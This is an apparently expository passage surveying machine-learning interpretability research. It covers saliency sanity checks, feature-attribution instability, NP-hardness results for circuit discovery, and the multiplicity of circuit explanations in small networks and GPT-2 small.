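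Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so judging these maps by eye would have been misleading.

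Passing such a test is weak evidence for a method. Integrated Gradients responds to the weights in f and g, yet it gives both models the same score. The meaning of a failure has also become less clear. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply to Adebayo and colleagues arguing that the outcome depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed a revised test that used images combining several objects or parts of objects. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the original failures theoretically. In some of these methods, high scores mark pixels that activate many neurons, and randomising the upper layers leaves that pattern mostly intact. The paper therefore treats the scores as reliable, but a map of what activates the lower layers is a poor guide to why the model chose one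 class over another.

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to the attribution method SplitLRP and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps from before and after randomising a network's last three layers. The paper acknowledges the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. Comparisons with randomised networks have since become important in testing sparse autoencoders too.

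### Retrained models and the world outside them

Much of the recent work compares several trained models with each other instead of comparing a trained model with a random one. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from accurate models that differed only in their random seeds. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that agreement between seeds was mostly below 0.6. LIME did only slightly better than randomly shuffled scores in most cases, while Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method.

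Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. If income and debt ratio contain much the same information, one good model may rely mostly on income and another, equally good, mostly on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse when the model is retrained. A stable ranking must misdescribe one of the models, unless it declares a tie and so gives up ranking every variable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, at the price of reporting ties. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since Integrated Gradients has both.)

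These reversals need not worry someone explaining a single deployed model, because the models themselves differ. They matter to a scientist who wants to learn from the scores which variables are important in the world, and even perfectly stable scores can mislead that scientist. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model predicts Y from two inputs, X₂, which is noise unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The model X₁ + X₂ predicts Y perfectly, and it uses X₂ only to cancel the noise in X₁. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to variables like X₂.

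Averaging over retrained models would not help, because the best model needs X₂. Haufe and colleagues suggest a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to adjust for this. A high score for age would then correctly describe the model's calculation, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the disease is related to age.

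## The computational hardness of finding circuits

A circuit can be a short and accurate explanation of a behaviour and still be impractical to find. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10^23 circuits of ten neurons, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about eight million years to try them all. Computational complexity theorists have shown that, for several reasonable definitions of a circuit, no method can be fast on every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

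A large number of candidate circuits does not by itself prove that finding circuits is hard. Suppose an engineer wants to connect 20 towns with 19 cable links as cheaply as possible. There are 20^18 possible networks, or about 2.6 × 10^23, yet a computer can always find the cheapest one in a fraction of a second. It sorts the 190 possible links by cost and goes down the list, adding each link unless its two towns are already connected. A proof that finding circuits is hard has to show that no shortcut of this sort works in general.

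### Polynomial time, NP and beyond

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists call a problem tractable if it has such an algorithm. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while 2^n is about 10^301. This definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps would also be too slow to use.

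P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether a group of 1,000 people includes 20 who all know each other. Checking a proposed list of 20 means checking only 190 pairs, though finding the list may be hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. It includes the problem of whether a Boolean formula is true under every assignment, because a single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

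Nearly all the hardness results below depend on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists think they differ, partly because decades of work on thousands of NP-complete problems have not produced such an algorithm for any of them.

Some problems seem harder still, such as finding a chess move that wins whatever the opponent replies. Even checking a proposed move is difficult, because it means considering every reply. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, consists of problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Both the choice and the cases must have short descriptions, and a computer must be able to check each combination quickly. Theorists believe, again without proof, that the hardest of these problems are harder than anything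 in NP.

A hard problem may be manageable when some quantity k is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. An algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs only about a million for k = 10 and n = 1,000. Trying every circuit of k neurons takes roughly n^k steps for small k, which does not qualify because the exponent of n grows with k. "W[1]-hard" problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, assuming another unproved conjecture that resembles P ≠ NP.

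### Circuit questions as exact problems

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies a wide range of circuit questions in this way. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, and a circuit is any subset of the neurons together with the connections among them. Given a network M, an input x and a size limit u, the basic problem is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) when all the other neurons are removed. This is a local problem because the circuit has to match the network only on known inputs, whereas a global circuit has to match it on every possible input.

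Their main results for perceptrons are as follows, with u as the size limit throughout:

| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: find up to u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: find up to u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: find up to u neurons that produce another input's output when they take their activations from it and the rest do not | NP-complete | NP-hard |
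| Necessary circuit: find up to u neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: decide whether the output survives the removal of any u neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting the sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Concept neurons: find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Open |
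| Quasi-minimal sufficient or patched circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

(#P is a class of counting problems, and its hardest members are at least as hard as anything in NP.)

The columns differ in the first row because a global circuit is harder to check than a local one. A local circuit can be checked by running it and comparing its output with the network's. Checking a global circuit requires ruling out a disagreement on every input, so finding one has the same form as the chess player's task. The difference matters in practice because Boolean satisfiability solvers are very good, and any NP-complete problem can be efficiently translated into one they can work on. Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying this for local circuits. No such translation exists for global sufficient circuits unless the second level of the hierarchy collapses into NP.

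Many researchers would be happy with a minimal circuit of any size, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. The classification leaves open the complexity of finding one, both locally and globally. The hardness results for minimal circuits apply when size is also limited.

### How a social network becomes a neural network

The proof for local sufficient circuits starts from the problem of finding a group of people who all know each other, which theorists call the clique problem and which is NP-complete. Suppose that 20 people attend a party, that 50 pairs of them are acquainted, and that we want to know whether some four people all know each other. Four people form six pairs. The proof turns the party into a network:

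1. Create an input neuron with the value 1, a neuron for each person that copies this value, a neuron for each acquainted pair, and an output neuron. This makes 72 neurons.
2. Connect each pair neuron to its two people with weights of 1, and give it a bias of −1. It then produces 1 if both people's neurons are present and 0 if either is missing.
3. Let the output neuron add up the pair neurons with a bias of −5 and answer "yes" if the total is positive. It needs at least six active pairs to do so. The full network has 50, so its answer is "yes".
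4. Ask for a sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons.

If four people all know each other, their four neurons, their six pair neurons, the input and the output make a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons. Conversely, any sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons must include the input, the output and at least six active pair neurons, which leaves room for at most four person neurons. Each active pair neuron requires the neurons of both its people, and four people form only six pairs, so all four must know each other.

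The same construction works for any party and any group size. (If there are too few acquainted pairs for such a group to exist, the answer is no, and no network is needed.) A fast method for finding small circuits in every network would therefore solve the clique problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

### Depth, width and approximation

The network in this proof has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, however large the graph is. The size of the circuit depends only on the size of the clique. Since the clique problem is W[1]-hard when the clique size is the parameter, finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even if all these quantities are small, and building shallower models would not remove the difficulty.

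The network's width is not fixed, because the layer of pair neurons grows with the party. The construction therefore does not show whether the problem is hard for networks that are narrow but deep. If depth and width are both small, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the whole network is then small enough to search exhaustively. Such a search is impractical even for a network with four layers of 250 neurons, which has 2^1000 subsets of neurons.

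Even a nearly minimal circuit can be hard to find. Again assuming standard conjectures, Adolfi and colleagues rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit. They also rule out a family of algorithms that could come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, however small, by taking more computing time. Neither result excludes a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the minimum size, which might be good enough for many purposes. For necessary circuits, their proof does exclude such an algorithm, whether the limit is twice the minimum or any other fixed multiple.

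The negative results also extend to algorithms that may fail occasionally, including fast ones that err on only a small number of networks of each size. But a method that fails on many networks could still succeed on nearly all of them, including all those that people actually train.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

The paper also has a constructive half. In a minimal sufficient circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops reproducing the output if that neuron is removed. A quasi-minimal circuit has to have only one known breaking point. For a given input, Adolfi and colleagues find such a circuit by binary search:

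1. Put the neurons in some order, and imagine removing them one by one. The full network reproduces the output, and the empty one does not.
2. Test the network with the first half of the neurons removed. If it still works, the search continues among larger removals. If it fails, the search continues among smaller ones.
3. Keep halving the range until two neighbouring networks remain, one that works and one that fails. The working network is the circuit, and the neuron that separates it from the other is the breaking point.

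For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests instead of 10^23, because it searches only a single sequence of circuits and returns whatever it finds there.

The result is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and a neuron whose removal from that circuit breaks it. A similar search finds a set of neurons that, when patched, steer the network to a chosen output on several inputs, along with one neuron whose restoration undoes the effect on at least one input. Both are useful for experiments, but the guarantee is weak. If removing the first neuron breaks the behaviour and no later network in the sequence works, the circuit is the entire network. Finding a small circuit depends on removing neurons in a good order, for example one based on gradients that puts the least important neurons first. The neuron that breaks the circuit may also be unnecessary in the full network, where another route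 can lead to the same output.

Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain why existing tools have a mixed record. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 considers one component at a time and removes it if the effect on behaviour is small enough. Because the method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would account for circuits that contain superfluous parts. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that the gap between local and global problems partly explains why some circuits match a model on test data but fail elsewhere. This explanation is less convincing, because a researcher who checks a circuit only on test data can be misled even if the global problem is easy.

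Limiting the size of the group of neurons being tested also helps, because checking local robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in that size. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and testing the removal of each one is feasible for a small network.

### The earlier work on explaining inputs

This research grew out of work on how hard it is to explain a decision in terms of the input variables. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. Another kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, such as the paper being over 10 pages long and using a font smaller than 11 points.

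For a model with a single neuron, finding either the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. One can rank the inputs by influence and fix the most influential ones until the rest can no longer reverse the decision. For multilayer perceptrons, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it, though they do not insist that this is the right notion of interpretability. One difficulty is that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, although anyone can follow a small tree by reading it.

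*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended this work from single decisions to a model's behaviour on all inputs. The global question is easier in theory than the local one, the reverse of the pattern for sufficient circuits. If every combination of input values is possible, the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output is unique and consists of every input that can affect the output. Because there is no need to choose between sets, the problem's complexity drops from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. The answer is often unhelpful, though, because nearly every input affects some decision.

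A weaker definition of explanation makes the global problem even easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) requires a set of inputs to determine the output only with a chosen average probability over a fixed dataset. It shows that, under this definition, an algorithm can find a global explanation with no superfluous inputs in polynomial time, even for a neural network, while the local version remains NP-hard.

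Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, examines how hard it is to check that a single input variable is unnecessary. The problem is coNP-complete if the model is given as a compact program rather than a full table of its answers. One pair of cases that differ only in that variable and require different outputs proves that it is needed, but proving that it is unnecessary requires ruling out every such pair. Simas illustrates the difference with a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve all its predictions on 510 held-out examples, but 15 were needed across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Establishing the second figure was easy because the model was a decision tree, so Simas could compare its 121 leaves instead of running every input.

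Exact SHAP scores, which average an input's effect over every order of revealing the inputs, can also be hard to compute. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that computing one is #P-complete for linear classifiers, even when the inputs are independent. SHAP has a simple formula for a linear model's numerical output, but the threshold that turns this number into a yes or no makes the computation hard. A linear classifier is a neural network with one neuron, so exact scores for yes/no networks in general are at least as hard to compute. For a single decision tree, computing exact scores takes polynomial time.

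SHAP scores are easier to approximate than to compute exactly. If the inputs are independent, 10,000 randomly chosen feature orders and reference cases are enough to estimate a yes/no model's SHAP score to within about 0.02 with 95% probability.

### From the theorems to real networks

These results imply that circuit discovery in large language models is hopeless only if several further premises hold, and some of those premises are weaker than others.

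The weakest assumption is that trained networks resemble the hard instances. Those instances encode another problem, such as who knows whom at a party, in a network's connections, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to do this. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because too little is known about trained networks to assume that their circuits are easier to find. They accept that real networks could have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, since the same failures would occur if the behaviour had no small circuit or if researchers measured faithfulness badly. Redundancy could make the search easier, because it is more likely to succeed when there are many valid circuits, although these circuits may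 offer competing explanations.

The restriction to multilayer perceptrons is a smaller problem. Transformers contain perceptrons, so searching a transformer for circuits of individual neurons should be at least as hard. But many studies search among attention heads and whole layers instead. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 groups of three, and a computer can test every one. Larger groups quickly become too numerous to test them all, but the proof about neurons does not show that searching among such coarse components must be hard.

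Requiring a circuit to agree exactly with the network also matters less than one might expect. The outputs in the proofs are yes or no, so the circuit only has to reach the same decision. Because the problem is already NP-hard for a single input, tolerating errors on a tenth of a dataset would not make the worst case easy. Tolerance might still help a great deal on typical networks, as it does for SHAP, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximate outputs as future work.

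The premise that researchers need the smallest circuit is more doubtful, because an explanation with 30 neurons is hardly worse than one with 28. The theorems would matter more if practical methods returned circuits ten times larger than necessary, but this is hard to check without a good estimate of the minimum size.

Finally, good heuristics often solve NP-hard problems, as they do for satisfiability in chip design. Adolfi and colleagues reply that people tend to underestimate the limits of heuristics on such problems. The two points are compatible. The theorems give a good reason not to expect one fast method that works on every network, but a much weaker reason to expect failure on any particular network.

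### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what stronger guarantees require in practice. They use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within certain limits for every input in some region. To check a circuit, they feed the same input to the circuit and the full network, and use the verifier to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs around each chosen example, so it is stronger than a local test but weaker than a global one. They can also certify that the circuit keeps working for every set of values that the removed components could take on inputs from such a region. This addresses the complaint that replacing activations with zero or an average is arbitrary.

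The experiments used small image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks, and compared certified circuits with circuits that the same greedy procedure found by testing samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the sampled circuits averaged 16 components and stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits averaged 19 components and always stayed within the tolerance, but each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one. On TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft on the ground, the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance in only 9.5% of cases, and certification took three minutes. Certifying against changes in the removed components took up to 90 minutes.

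Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a toy model that combines six components by exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, so the output is always x₂. Using v₁ to v₆ for the components in that order:

- {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm, since they cancel out.
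- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller part of it works.
- {v₁} is the smallest circuit of all.

A greedy search that removes components one at a time can stop at a locally minimal circuit, even though two of its components could be removed together. This cannot happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Greedy search then finds a subset-minimal circuit with one check per component. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees ensure monotonicity if any mixture of activations from different inputs is a state the network can reach. This condition is demanding because the activations of different components are often correlated.

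When monotonicity holds, researchers can also look for the smallest circuit. They identify small groups of components that no working circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest set that includes at least one member of every such group is the smallest circuit. Finding that set is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it well. With groups of up to three components, the method gave a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size, which proved it was the smallest possible.

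The verifier is the main obstacle to using the method on a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect the method to apply to more models as verification improves.

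## When many incompatible explanations fit the same network

Even if we could find circuits quickly, we would still have to decide which one to believe. Several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well while using different neurons or suggesting different algorithms. In networks small enough to search, researchers have often found thousands of such circuits.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would always determine its value. Suppose two people only ever step onto a scale together. Repeated readings give their combined weight very precisely, but if the total is 140 kg, they could weigh 60 kg and 80 kg or 70 kg each. Their individual weights are not identifiable, and more readings of the same kind will not help. Finding them requires a different measurement, such as weighing one person alone, or an added assumption, such as that the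 two weigh the same.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. The paper calls two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse account and a detailed one can therefore both be right. Researchers seldom state that they expect a unique explanation, but they habitually write about "the circuit" for a task, as Méloux and colleagues point out.

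### Every explanation of a tiny network

The paper's main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can check every possible circuit. The paper applies the two strategies that researchers use on larger models to this network.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

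So many labellings are possible because the gate a neuron computes depends on the cut-off chosen to separate activations that count as "0" from those that count as "1". In another network of the same shape, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off near zero, this neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.32, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. In one circuit with five such neurons, choices like this led to 24 different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

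The other strategy starts with an algorithm and tests whether the network implements it, using interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input but gives an intermediate variable the value it would have had on another input. It then makes the same swap in the matching neurons of the network and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs to check. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

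Some of this variety comes from requiring every variable to be 0 or 1. The neuron with three levels of activity tracks how many inputs are 1, and NAND and NOR are both rough descriptions of that count. A researcher could replace both labels with a single one by allowing variables with three values. But this would not merge circuits made of different neurons or give a reason to prefer one of the 85 over the others.

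### Wider networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The labelling counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

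With the width fixed at three, the counts instead fell as the number of logic gates the network had to learn rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit a vast number of tasks into their neurons. But they are also far wider than these networks, and nobody knows whether width or the number of tasks has the stronger effect at that scale.

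Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They searched its last layers, which formed a small network of their own, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these. The result shows that non-uniqueness can occur with realistic data, but it provides little evidence about wide layers because the part they searched was hardly larger than the XOR network.

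### One language model, thousands of analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much an explanation of a real language model, GPT-2 small, depends on the analyst's choices. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An analyst looking for a circuit must choose a search method, a way of ablating components, a score for the results and several other settings. Mahale took all the options from published implementations and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which made it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

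One of the seven search methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the required threshold for 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard claim about where the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread.

Two randomly chosen settings gave different claims in 73.2% of pairs. If nine claims were equally common, 88.9% of pairs would differ. The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour is widely distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers. These two claims could both be true if the few strongest connections are in the late layers and many weaker ones are in the early layers, although Mahale considers them contradictory. A third of the circuits had ten connections,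 while more than a quarter had 10,000.

Differences in size therefore explain much of the disagreement. Requiring every analyst to use the same score reduces it only to 59.4%. The strictest control compares circuits of equal size and considers only which layers they point to, and it leaves 27.1%. If the claim also includes how widely the behaviour is spread, the figure for circuits of equal size is 27.5%, against 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits. These averages conceal large differences between sizes:

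| Connections in circuit | Circuits found | Disagreement, real circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The smaller circuits contain some information about the model, since they agree with each other more often than random ones do. Large random circuits always agree, but only because so many connections touch every component of the model. The overall disagreement rate for real circuits is low largely because the largest ones never disagree. At every size below 5,000 connections, the rate is between 34% and 58%.

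The study covers one small model and one task. Larger models have more components in which circuits could differ, but Mahale does not predict whether disagreement would rise or fall in them. A replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, was registered but not yet run when the paper appeared.

### Circuits as evidence for regulators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a company used a circuit as evidence of that logic, a second analyst with the same model and software might well produce a different account. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, and considers thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. For GPT-2 small, 41% of the settings led to the most common claim.

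None of the provisions Mahale quotes mentions circuits, and the thresholds are Mahale's own, so the study does not show that such filings would be unlawful. But it does give regulators a good reason to ask what other settings would have produced before relying on a single circuit.

Agreement would not be enough by itself, though. An analyst who considered only circuits with 10,000 connections would get perfect agreement, but so would someone who picked connections at random. A sensible rule would therefore require the claim to do better than a random baseline as well. The company filing the claim would also decide which settings count as defensible, although it would have to cite a source for each.

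### Different circuits, same computation

Perhaps many of these circuits only look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. The researchers varied how common the words were but kept the task the same, and extracted 75 circuits using the same method.

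The circuits overlapped surprisingly little. In the largest model, two circuits shared about 38% of their combined connections when found with different samples of equally common words, and about 37% when found with words of different frequency. Yet the connections that appeared for only one frequency range were not specialised for it. Adding them to a shared core of connections helped with other ranges 81–97% as much as with their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges performed at least 99% as well as the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialisation".

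To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the resulting circuits. They acknowledge that the tests could have missed very small differences, differences between token positions, and differences between features inside a component. The test also has to be strict about which connections it keeps. Many studies keep every output of any component in the circuit, and doing so here made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were.

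Mahale checked whether different circuits for GPT-2 small gave correct answers on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it may seem. The circuits' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95%, depending on their size. Circuits near 51% barely perform the task, so differences between them reveal little about how the model performs it. Those near 95% could share a mechanism and still make their rare mistakes on different examples, which would also give a low kappa. The two studies are also hard to compare directly, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method. One method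 applied consistently probably finds variants of the same mechanism, while analysts using very different settings probably find circuits that behave differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. This helps to locate a mechanism but doesn't settle how to interpret it, because even a single circuit in the XOR network had hundreds of labellings.

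### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such problems have a common cause. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

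The equivalent in AI is a method that finds an explanation even in a network with random weights, as some saliency methods did in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The paper turns such comparisons into a statistical test. One applies the method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and counts the random versions that score at least as well. Then

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

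Twenty random versions are enough for p to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

The paper applied this test to linear probes that used the activations of the language model BERT to detect whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The test can also support a finding, as it did for probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the final layers of Pythia-160m. These did clearly better than probes on randomised versions of the model.

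Comparison with random networks rules out explanations that would fit almost anything, but it gives no basis for choosing between two that both pass. The paper describes this lack of identifiability as the deeper problem and distinguishes two sources of it. Underspecification means the data are consistent with many explanations, as when several probes fit the same activations equally well. (Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since retraining one can produce a different dictionary.) Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

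The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. Once these are fixed, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best. If several do equally well, researchers should report them all, not just one. Reporting them all makes the problem visible but does not remove it. For the XOR network, a complete report would list tens of thousands of labellings.

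### Shrinking the set

Stricter criteria can sometimes reduce the number of explanations to one, but not always. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either component is 1, so its output always equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce this behaviour. Preferring small circuits rules out {A, B} but does not distinguish {A} from {B}, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

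Intervening on the network shows which circuit is correct. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it omits A. Setting B to 1 instead refutes {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts the result of every such experiment, so preferring small circuits leads to the wrong answers in this case.

Adding more questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. But it matters how the criteria are defined. Wang and colleagues, who mapped a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small in 2022, required a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a model in which one component performs the whole task and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit with all three components and the circuit with only the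 first both meet the formal definitions of all three criteria. The larger circuit passes because Wang and colleagues' minimality test checks components one at a time, so it can accept a circuit that is only locally minimal.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the remaining explanations. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy did not single out one algorithm even for XOR. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can pass this test if the mapping between algorithm and network can be complicated enough.

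### The dispute over subspace patching

Richer interventions can also produce misleading results. Researchers often suspect that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so they patch only that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length one, a is the normal activation and a′ is the activation on another input, the patched activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

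Distributed alignment search uses training to find a direction in a network's activations along which patching has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can have this effect even if the model does not normally use that direction to carry the relevant information.

In the simplest example, an input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore equals x and seems to come from the third value. The first value varies but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. If the input is 1 and we patch in the activation for an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two values, the patch adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes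 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third value with 5.

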